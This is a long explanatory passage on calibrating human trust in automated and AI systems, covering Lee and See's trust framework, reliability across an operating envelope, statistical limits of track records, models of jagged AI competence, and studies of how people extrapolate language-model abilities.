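# Matching users' trust in AI systems to what the systems can and cannot do

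## What does it mean to trust a system across its whole working range?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an automated system and how capable it is. The term also covers the process of bringing the two into line. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying it as automatic control spread through cockpits, ships and process plants. The same ideas now apply to driver assistance, medical software and language models.

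People can trust a system too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, describes cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. At a set of paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

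People base their trust in a system mostly on what they have seen it do, but its reliability may vary across conditions they have never seen. A driver whose lane-keeping system has worked well for months in clear weather has learned little from that about how it behaves in snow. One possible remedy is transparency, which means giving users information about what a system does, how it works, what it is for and where it fails. This information can include stated limits, live signals of confidence, explanations of particular outputs, or a model's own statements about itself. Experiments can test whether any of these brings trust into line with a system's reliability across its whole working range, but the experiments are hard to interpret without a few definitions.

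### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, in Lee and See's sense, is a user's attitude that a system will help achieve the user's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task. Trustworthiness is how capable and reliable the system is, whatever users believe.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are different things, as the example of a driver with a navigation app shows. In her home town she trusts the app highly but doesn't rely on it at all, because she knows the way. Abroad, at night, after the app has twice sent her down a dead end, she trusts it very little but relies on it completely, because she has nothing better. The app's trustworthiness is how good its routes are on those particular roads, which doesn't depend on what she thinks or does.

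Experiments have found something similar. Lee and See report a study of a vehicle navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also distort the comparison. In another experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, even though it copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

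Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

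The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is an intention. This definition gets confused with Lee and See's. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) attributes the "willingness" definition to Lee and See, who quote it but choose a different one. The confusion affects how trust is measured. If trust means being willing to act, an operator who keeps manual control because the workload is light will count as distrustful, whatever she thinks of the machine.

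### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which shows up as failures to monitor it or as biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who must work alongside the machine, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

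Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the hours when nothing is wrong. Over a thousand hours, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times when there is none. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly, because about ten of every eleven alarms are false, but will very likely ignore the real one too.

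Misuse and disuse are behaviors. The corresponding attitudes are overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its capability warrants, and undertrust, which means trusting it less than its capability warrants (Lee and See call this "distrust"). Overtrust can lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but neither has to, for the reasons already given. The driver who follows a bad app through a foreign city does so without overtrusting it.

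### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See graph the user's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. The user is well calibrated on the diagonal, where trust equals capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent undertrust.

Matching trust to capability at a single level is not much of an achievement, and Lee and See add two further properties. The first, resolution, is how finely a user's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a set of tools ranges from dreadful to superb but a user's trust in them ranges only from "fairly good" to "good", resolution is poor.

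Specificity describes whether a user trusts the right part of the system at the right time. Functional specificity means that the user decides how much to trust each function and mode separately, rather than the machine as a whole. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes over time and from one context to another. People are capable of at least some functional specificity. In laboratory simulations of process plants, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Lee and See note that how finely operators make these distinctions depends on their goals and the information they have.

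Lee and See, drawing on earlier work by Lee and Moray, divide that information into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the current use falls within what they intended. These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds on which people trust one another.

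For the navigation app, performance information is the driver's memory of good and bad routes, or a published accuracy figure. Process information might be that the app computes routes from a stored map that its makers update twice a year. Purpose information might be that the makers designed the app for cars.

Knowing how a navigation app works and what it was designed for lets a user draw conclusions about roads she has never driven. If she knows the map's update schedule, she can infer that a bypass opened last month will be missing. A lorry driver who learns that the app is meant for cars has reason to worry about low bridges before reaching one. Lee and See make the general point that knowing the process helps a user estimate performance, and knowing the designer's intent helps her estimate the process. Much of the hope placed in transparency depends on these inferences, because performance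 information alone covers only the conditions that somebody has tested or experienced.

Trust based on several kinds of information also tends to be more stable than trust with a single basis, which can swing sharply. People don't always acquire these kinds of trust in the same order. In one experiment, operators who were given a written description of what the automation was for began with high trust based on its purpose, before they had any record of its performance. Couples are said to develop trust in the opposite order, starting with performance and working up to faith.

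Lee and See say that making information about a system available will not by itself produce appropriate trust, because people do not take it in by analysis alone. They also trust by analogy, putting a system in a category and treating it like the other members, and by feeling, which in Lee and See's model influences analysis more than analysis influences it. A user may therefore have already decided that a system is a competent kind of machine before reading a correct statement of its limits.

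### The operating envelope

Let c be a condition, meaning a kind of task and the circumstances in which the system does it. The system's reliability in that condition, r(c), is the probability that its output will be good enough for the user's purpose. The operating envelope is the whole range of conditions in which someone may use the system, including those where it fails, with the value of r(c) for each. Let t(c) be the reliability the user expects in condition c, which is the part of trust that can be compared directly with r(c). A user is fully calibrated when t(c) = r(c) for every c.

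Philosophers also have a reason to specify what trust covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that people rarely trust one another completely, and that usually A trusts B to do X, or trusts B in some domain. For example, someone can reasonably trust a friend with a secret but not with a car.

Full calibration demands much more than a single level of trust that matches the system's average. Suppose the app's reliability differs across three kinds of road, and the driver knows its overall success rate and applies that rate everywhere. The figures are invented.

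| Kind of road | Share of trips | Reliability r(c) | Trust at the average | Error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 70% | 99% | 93.3% | −5.7 points |
| Established town streets | 20% | 95% | 93.3% | −1.7 points |
| Recently altered roads | 10% | 50% | 93.3% | +43.3 points |

Weighted by the share of trips, her errors cancel to exactly zero, so she is perfectly calibrated on average. Yet on altered roads she expects the app to succeed nine times in ten when it succeeds only about half the time. Those roads make up a tenth of her driving but produce three quarters of the app's failures. In Lee and See's terms, her trust is at the right overall level but has no resolution or specificity. Conversely, a driver who expected a success rate exactly 20 points too low on every road would rank the conditions perfectly but undertrust the app in all of them.

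A user can only match her trust to differences she can detect, which limits how finely it is useful to divide the conditions. If the driver cannot tell an altered road from an established street, her best estimate for either is the app's success rate across both, which is 80%. Warning her about altered roads helps little unless she can tell when she is on one. This problem is worst with language models, because their reliability differs sharply between tasks that look alike to a user, a pattern people call jaggedness.

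Conditions can also be divided too finely. If each one contains a single case, r(c) is either one or zero, since the app gets that case right or it does not. To be calibrated, users would then have to know in advance whether the app will be right each time. So c should include only what someone could in principle know before the outcome.

Trust can also match a system's abilities by luck. A driver's expectations of an app might be exactly right even though a cousin made them up. Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which is placed in something trustworthy, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Either can occur without the other. The review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) equates calibrated trust with well-grounded trust and notes that philosophers would not call a chance match justified. The lucky driver is as safe as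 an informed one until the app is next updated, when only the informed driver has a basis for revising her expectations.

Failures still happen when trust is fully calibrated. Someone who relies on the app on town streets, expecting it to be right 95% of the time, will take a bad route about once in twenty trips. She may still be right to keep using it if the alternative is a paper map. Calibration gives her a sound basis for deciding, in each condition, whether the likely harm from a failure justifies checking.

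### Following capability without chasing outcomes

Lee and See want trust to have temporal specificity, meaning that it reflects moment-to-moment fluctuations in the automation's capability. This seems to conflict with trusting a system across its whole working range. A user whose trust matches the whole range ought to be steady, and should not lose or regain faith in the app with each turn it gets wrong or right.

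The conflict goes away once we separate capability in a situation from the outcome just observed there. Suppose the app sends the driver the wrong way on an established street, where r(c) is 95%. Its capability there is still 95%, because a 95% success rate includes one failure in twenty. Half a mile on, she passes a sign announcing a new road layout. Nothing has gone wrong there yet, but c has changed and r(c) has fallen to 50%. Well-calibrated trust barely changes after the wrong turn but drops at the sign. The function t(c) can therefore stay fixed while the user's trust changes a great deal from moment to moment, because c changes.

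Lee and See count adjustment to context as part of temporal specificity. They conclude that trust is "more than a simple reflection of the performance of the automation", since appropriate trust depends on understanding how context affects capability. They cite work in which training helped air traffic controllers trust decision aids more appropriately when the aids' reliability depended on the situation. A 1994 study by Riley found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

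When users learn from experience alone, their trust lags behind changes in the system's capability. Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation described how operators' trust changed over time, and that their time-series model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The simplest equation of that type is τ · dT/dt = C − T, where T is trust, C is capability as the user experiences it, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden drop in C, trust closes about 63% of the gap in time τ and the rest ever more slowly. A user with a smaller τ adjusts faster, but in this model even the fastest user starts to adjust only after the drop, whereas the driver who reads the road sign can adjust before it.

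Outcomes still matter, because a user seldom knows r(c) and outcomes are evidence about it. Five wrong turns in a row on a supposedly easy street suggest that the system is less reliable there than she thought, or that the street has changed. But it is a mistake to equate the latest result with the system's capability.

### The model's confidence and the user's trust

Trust calibration, which concerns what a person expects of a system, is easy to confuse with confidence calibration, which is a property of the model alone. A model's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, those it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and so on.

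A model's probabilities can be well calibrated when its users' trust is not, and vice versa. A model may attach accurate probabilities to its answers while its users ignore them and believe every answer. Another may report 99% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, but a user who has learned to read 99% as 70% has well-calibrated trust in an overconfident model.

Confidence calibration is also usually measured as an average over many kinds of question, so it can hide the same problem as the driver's 93.3%. Suppose that half of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are about history and half are about tax law. If 95% of the history answers and 65% of the tax answers are right, the model is right 80% of the time overall and appears well calibrated. A user who relies on that 80% for a tax question will overestimate the model's accuracy by 15 points. Accurate confidence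 helps users judge a system across its operating envelope only to the extent that it is accurate within each condition and presented in a form they take seriously.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. On the standard view, trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in the philosopher Katherine Hawley's phrase, and machines lack that factor. The usual test is whether the one relied on could betray us, rather than only disappoint us. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper shaped the modern debate, imagined Immanuel Kant's neighbours timing their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on him only as one relies on an alarm clock. Baier thought the extra factor was reliance on the other person's goodwill, while others have proposed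 a commitment or an obligation.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself. He lists five conditions for trust: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in its competence, vulnerability to its actions, the possibility of betrayal, and a view about its motives. He says AI can meet the first three, but it cannot betray anyone because it has no emotions and no responsibility for its actions. It therefore satisfies only the "rational" account of trust, in which motives do not matter, and Ryan says this is just reliance. He thinks calling it trust is harmful because it encourages people to see machines as human and diverts responsibility from the firms that make and use them. *Data over dialogue* (2025) similarly argues that what others call trust in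 medical AI is either mere reliance or trust in its developers.

Lee and See concede much of this. They write that automation lacks intentions, which is a problem especially for the purpose basis of trust, because loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that users attribute motives to machines anyway, especially when the machine talks. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) instead makes reliance the basic relation, since nobody disputes that people rely on machines, and treats trust as a property of that reliance. Trust is then roughly how efficiently a person relies appropriately on a system, and that efficiency can come either from monitoring the system little or from having strong confidence in its reliability.

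Who is right makes very little difference to matching expectations to reliability, because the definition of full calibration refers to what the user expects and how often the system succeeds, and neither involves goodwill. A reader who agrees with Ryan can replace "trust" with "expected reliability" throughout without changing the result of any experiment on the subject. Ryan's worry about responsibility is still fair, though, because a maker who publishes a system's limits does not by itself make the system's failures the user's fault.

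Questions about honesty do depend on the distinction. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that an honest act is one that gives another person reasons for trust, in the full sense of trust that can be betrayed. The concept of honesty then applies only to things that it is appropriate to treat as persons. They apply this argument to "Scientist AI", a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues that is supposed to be safe partly because it has no agency and partly because it is honest. They say that if it has no agency, it cannot be honest or dishonest, and its defenders should base their case on its reliability as a tool.

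The same choice arises whenever a language model tells a user that it is unsure. Someone who regards the model as a tool will treat the remark like a fuel gauge reading. Someone who regards it as a person may take the remark as an assurance, which would give them a right to feel deceived if it was false. Both need to know how often the model is right when it says it is unsure.

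## Why does a good track record say so little about a system's limits?

Users can estimate how often a system is right by using it and keeping count. The result depends both on how reliable the system is in each condition and on how often they happened to meet that condition.

### A success rate is a weighted average

Take a bookkeeper, with invented figures, whose program reads invoices and enters the amounts. It gets 99% of routine invoices right but only 50% of unusual ones, such as handwritten bills. If w(c) is the share of her work that falls in condition c, the success rate she should expect is the sum of w(c) × r(c) over all the conditions. When 95% of her invoices are routine, that comes to

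0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 96.6%.

Then her firm takes on a group of small builders who write their bills by hand, and half of her invoices are now unusual. The program's success rate falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50% = 74.5%. The program has not changed, but it now gets about one invoice in four wrong instead of one in 29.

She could not have predicted the drop from her old record, because many different programs would have produced the same one. A program that was right 96.6% of the time on every kind of invoice would have had that record too, and would have stayed at 96.6% when the builders arrived. Past records can even rank two programs in the wrong order. A competitor that gets 95% of routine invoices and 90% of unusual ones right would score 94.8% on the old mix, nearly two points worse than hers, but 92.5% on the new one, 18 points better. The two would score the same if unusual invoices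 made up about 9% of the work.

A short record is even less informative. After 20 invoices on the old mix, there is a 36% chance that she has seen no unusual ones, and about an even chance that she has seen no mistakes. Even a careful statistician could not learn much from such a small sample.

### Sixty successes in a row

The rule of three estimates how high a system's failure rate could be when it has no recorded failures. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 60 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

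If the system fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p that means p ≈ 3/n. For example, a system that fails 5% of the time would complete 60 tasks without a failure a little less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a more general formula that can be used for confidence levels above 95%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes roughly 4.6, and the same 60 successes rule out only failure rates above 7% or 8%.

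So 60 successes in a row are encouraging, but only modest evidence that a program is reliable. The bookkeeper's program fails on half of unusual invoices, yet it would still process 60 invoices from the old mix without an error about one time in eight.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to software. If the bookkeeper notices only half of the wrong entries, a clean run of 60 puts an upper limit of 5% on the rate of failures she would notice, and therefore about 10% on the rate of all failures.

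The bound also holds only for the conditions she sampled, in the proportions she sampled them. Suppose 57 of her 60 invoices were routine and three were unusual. She then has only three successes on unusual invoices, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on such invoices. If she saw no unusual invoices, she has no bound on their failure rate. To draw conclusions about conditions she hasn't seen, she has to assume something about how they relate to those she has.

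### Knowledge points and the gaps between them

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes such an assumption in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) and works out its consequences. The paper is theoretical and contains no data. The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

Tasks can be modelled as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies like a random walk along the line, so the difference between two tasks' answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the answers do not change smoothly along any stretch of the line.

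The AI system has the correct answer at certain scattered points, which Gans calls knowledge points. They fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, so the average gap between them is 1/λ. For a task inside a gap, the system's best guess lies on the straight line joining the answers at the two ends. In a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

σ² = d(X − d)/X.

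The error is zero at the ends of the gap, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. Gaps vary in length, so the error is small in some stretches of the line and large in others. A user who sees the tasks but not the knowledge points can't tell which stretch she is in.

Gans illustrates the next step with a bridge whose pylons stand for knowledge points and whose planks sag between them. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But in every 10 metres a walker spends 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can accept an average of up to 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's average is within her limit.

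Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more of the line, so a task chosen at random is more likely to land in one. The average gap that users experience is 1 + CV² times the plain average, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 and the factor is 1.36. When the knowledge points fall at random, CV is 1 and the factor is 2. In that case, a benchmark that tests each region of the line once makes the system look twice as good as it will seem in use.

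Gans then asks when someone should adopt the system. An answer is worth 1 − σ²/q to the user, where q is her tolerance for error (low when the stakes are high), and not using the system is worth zero. A "blind" user knows the system's average quality but not where the gaps are, so she has to use it for everything or for nothing. Her average error is a sixth of the experienced gap of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ), so she should adopt the system only if q ≥ 1/(3λ). If she used the plain average gap instead, she would adopt systems with as little as half the density of knowledge points she needs.

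### What it is worth to know where the gaps are

Now suppose the user can see σ² for each task before deciding whether to use the system. She uses it when σ² is at most q and does the other tasks some other way. Gans's formulas give the following average values per task, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1.

| Density of knowledge points | Using the system for every task | Using it only where it is reliable enough |
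|---|---|---|
| Half the break-even level | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| Break-even level | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Twice the break-even level | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Three times the break-even level | 0.67 | 0.68 |

At the break-even level, the blind user gains nothing from the system, while the informed user hands it about six tasks in ten and gains 0.34 per task overall. At half that density, a blind user should refuse the system, although someone who knew where it worked would find it useful. At three times the density, knowing where the gaps are adds only about 0.01.

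This is probably the clearest quantitative argument for transparency, and it suggests that local information matters most for systems that are nearly good enough to use for everything. But the right-hand column assumes a perfect signal. Gans notes that the benefit shrinks as the signal gets noisier, until the user is no better off than with no signal.

### Why better systems still fail unevenly

In the model, scaling (adding data, computing power and engineering effort) means a higher density of knowledge points. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. The average error halves, and no task gets worse. But the walker still spends 80% of her time on long spans, which are still four times as long as the short ones. The same is true of randomly scattered points, for which CV is 1 at any density. Scaling improves average quality but leaves the system just as uneven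 relative to that average.

The placement of new points matters a great deal. Suppose the builders add one more pylon in each 10 metres. If they split the 8-metre span, the average span under the walker's feet falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6. If they split the 2-metre span, it falls only to 6.6. The engineer's average drops from 5 metres to 3.3 either way, so a benchmark that works like the engineer's average gives developers no special reason to fix the worst gaps.

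Scaling can still reduce the number of failures. In the model, any gap shorter than 4q is safe throughout, and at a high enough density of pylons nearly all gaps are that short. The extra pylons therefore help users who care about how many failures they will meet rather than how those failures are distributed.

Current AI systems do well on average but still fail in odd ways. Models capable of advanced mathematics, for example, still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many of the mugs have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had to solve the original question in each set. The researchers put every question to each model six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of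 getting a whole set right, with each of its four questions asked four times, was between 80.5% and 92.4%. Much of that drop comes from giving a model 16 chances to make a mistake. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these results shouldn't be read as failure rates for everyday use.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps using tools. Accuracy rose a lot over the period, but reliability rose only a little. The reliability score combined consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, and how well the agent's confidence predicted its success. It improved moderately in simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended research tasks.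 The study used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, but its results suggest that reliability does not simply follow from capability.

Some evidence, however, suggests that models may become less uneven as they improve. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a jaggedness index, which measures how widely a model's scores spread across tasks once each has been put on a human scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to settle the question, and Morris and colleagues give the figures only to illustrate their method. They expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be temporary.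 Still, the new model improved most where the old one was weakest. Gans's result that relative unevenness survives scaling holds only if new knowledge points fall at random, so developers can reduce that unevenness by targeting weak spots.

### Strengths that users never discover

Users are rarely told where a system is unreliable, so they have to find out for themselves. Gans models a user who expects similar tasks to have similar reliability, tries some, and revises her beliefs about tasks like them. If she always tests the task she is least sure of, her greatest remaining uncertainty falls over time, but more slowly the more ways tasks can differ. If reliability varies about as irregularly as a random walk, halving the model's upper bound on her uncertainty takes about four times as many tests when tasks differ along one dimension, and about a thousand times as many when they differ along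 nine.

Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", which overstates it a little. The theorem puts an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains, so it guarantees that she will learn at some minimum rate but does not prove that she couldn't learn faster.

Few people with real work to do will test a system on the tasks where they trust it least. Gans's cautious user hands over a task only when she is confident that the error will be tolerable, and she learns only from the tasks she hands over. For example, a lawyer who finds that a model drafts emails well but contracts badly may stop giving it contracts. If a new version drafts contracts perfectly a year later, its emails will look just as they would if contracts had not improved, so her experience will give her no reason to try again.

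Gans calls this the abstention trap. The proof assumes that results on one task carry no information about tasks beyond a certain distance from it. Improvements beyond that distance from the user's usual work therefore don't benefit her until she tries tasks there. Improvements closer to her usual work can lead her to try new tasks. If the model gets noticeably better at emails that discuss contract terms, the lawyer may try it on a short contract, and then on tasks further from email.

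Experience therefore corrects overtrust more readily than undertrust. Someone who trusts a system too much with a task will use it for that task and learn from the failures she notices, though sometimes only after they have done serious harm. If she trusts it too little, she won't use it, so she gets no evidence that she is wrong. This problem is less severe in practice than in the model, because the lawyer can also learn from her colleagues.

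### Where the model may fail

The inspection paradox depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line, and real tasks aren't. People may well ask most about the subjects they write most about, for which training data is plentiful. A walker who spent 90% of her time on the short spans would experience an average of 2.6 metres, much better than the engineer's 5. A retitled version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), states the condition more generally: a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are those the system handles worst. This claim is more defensible, but it means nobody can tell whether a benchmark overstates or understates performance in use without knowing the user's mix of tasks.

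Two other assumptions are mostly for convenience. The first is that tasks lie on a line, which keeps the formulas simple. Gans shows that overexposure to large gaps can also arise in more dimensions, though the exact multipliers may differ. The second is that knowledge points are evenly dense, which leaves out subjects that are thinly covered throughout, such as work in a rare language. Including those subjects would make performance more uneven.

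A stronger assumption is that the system makes the best possible use of what it has learned, so that all its errors come from gaps in coverage. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, gives a reason to doubt this. He trained small neural networks on a game in which the odds for the next round depend on a running total and on what happened in earlier rounds. Their average error was very small, but on test sequences he built, their worst predictions were about as wrong as if the network had confused the game's two sets of odds. When Tsiokos gave the networks the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, they misread at most 2 of 24,435 positions, compared with between 10 and 317 when he gave them the totals as plain numbers. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference, since the totals were the same in both formats. Tsiokos leaves open whether large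 networks behave in the same way as these tiny ones.

The most important assumption for a user is that similar tasks have similar reliability, because this would let her learn about one task from another. The results from Kelly and colleagues cast doubt on it. If a model failed a question because it lacked some skill, it should tend to fail the other three in the set as well, but this tendency is weak. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four questions correctly in 80.5% of sets, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. In most sets where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it had trouble with only one question. These failures aren't pure chance. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused hardly any trouble. In Gans's terms, some gaps are so narrow that a user could test the tasks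 on both sides without suspecting a gap between them.

### Can long experience reveal the whole range?

In principle, someone who has used a system for years, on all kinds of work, can know more about its limits than these arguments suggest. People can measure reliability in each condition, and a user who kept a separate tally for each kind of task would not be misled by an average, though keeping those tallies would take a lot of work.

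To be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 5% of a certain kind of invoice, the bookkeeper needs to see it handle about 60 of them without a failure. If that kind makes up 1% of her work, she will have to process around 6,000 invoices to get that many. If she wants the same assurance about ten kinds at once, she needs over 100 clean results for each, because each additional kind is another chance to be misled by luck. So she would have to seek out rare invoices and check every result against the original. She would also have to know in advance which differences between invoices matter, which is difficult if the gaps are as narrow as they seem to be for language models.

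Trying each task once isn't enough either. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the shortfall on whole sets came from questions a model got right only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend running the same task many times, varying the wording and the surroundings, and repeating the tests later to check for changes. They ran each task five times and had another model write five rewordings of it, which is far more than most users would do before relying on an answer.

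The system also has to stay the same long enough for the user to test it. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models in the main results of their November paper came out after that. If a user needs a thousand careful trials, the product may well change before she is halfway through.

Developers and independent testers are much better placed to do this, because they can run thousands of trials in a few days and share the results with everyone. Gans recommends that providers report performance separately for each category of task, so that organisations can weight the figures to match their own work. If the bookkeeper had been given the 99% and 50% figures, she could have calculated the 74.5% before her firm took on the builders.

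## How do people guess what a system can do from what they have seen?

Most users never get reliability figures for each task, so they extrapolate from what they have seen. Someone who watches a chatbot solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with school arithmetic, but won't conclude much about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Researchers have measured how people make these guesses and where the guesses go wrong.

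### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalisation function. It takes one question and the model's answer, and returns the probability that a person who has seen that answer would assign to the model answering another question correctly. In the notation used earlier, it describes how a result in one condition changes t(c), the reliability a user expects, in every other condition.

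To measure how people guess what a system can do, researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and the survey produced 18,972 of these judgments.

For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those as the survey went on. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right. So people extrapolate in fairly consistent ways. They also seem to react more to failure,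 since BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a changed estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some of these extrapolations failed badly. People who saw Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong. Llama-2 also kept track of which footballer was playing where after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identical puzzle.

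### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do. Two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries both may conclude, correctly, that the first is only good for arithmetic and, wrongly, that the second can do all mathematics. If she then gives the first model only arithmetic, it will get 100% right. If she gives the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get 67% right. The second model therefore has the worse record in use, even though it is at least as good on every question.

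The second model has still given her twice as many right answers. If a right answer helps her by 1 and a wrong one harms her by k, then for every question of each kind she gains 1 from the first model and 2 − k from the second. The better model leaves her worse off than the first only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models if one answers correctly every question the other does, and each gets some questions right and some wrong. This isn't very surprising, because users might give the better model only questions it fails. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

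The researchers scored eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect. One version of the score treated right and wrong answers equally, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. GPT-4 came first on this version with 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. Another version suited a user who relies on a model only when they are 99% confident that it is right. Alpaca came first on that version with 0.392, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

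The reversal is too small to support a strong conclusion. At the 99% setting, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, so they would doubt GPT-4's wrong answers only a point or two less than Alpaca's. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 having fewer wrong answers. The beliefs came from BERT, not from people deciding what to use a model for. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and both models and users have changed a lot since. The calculus example applies to models of any age, but the reversal may not hold for newer ones.

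### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI much as they judge one another, assuming that it has some overall level of ability and that tasks hard for people are also hard for it.

When we judge people's ability, it makes sense for a failure on an easy problem to lower our opinion much more than a failure on a hard one. Suppose strong students get 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right, while weak students get 60% and 5%. Weak students then fail easy problems eight times as often as strong students (40% against 5%), but fail hard ones only about twice as often (95% against 50%).

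Expecting more failures on harder problems makes sense for a person, but less so for a machine whose failures don't follow human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 school maths problems, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The 911 people who predicted its results trusted it too much on the easiest problems, where they expected it to get about 90% right, and too little on the hardest, where they expected about 65%.

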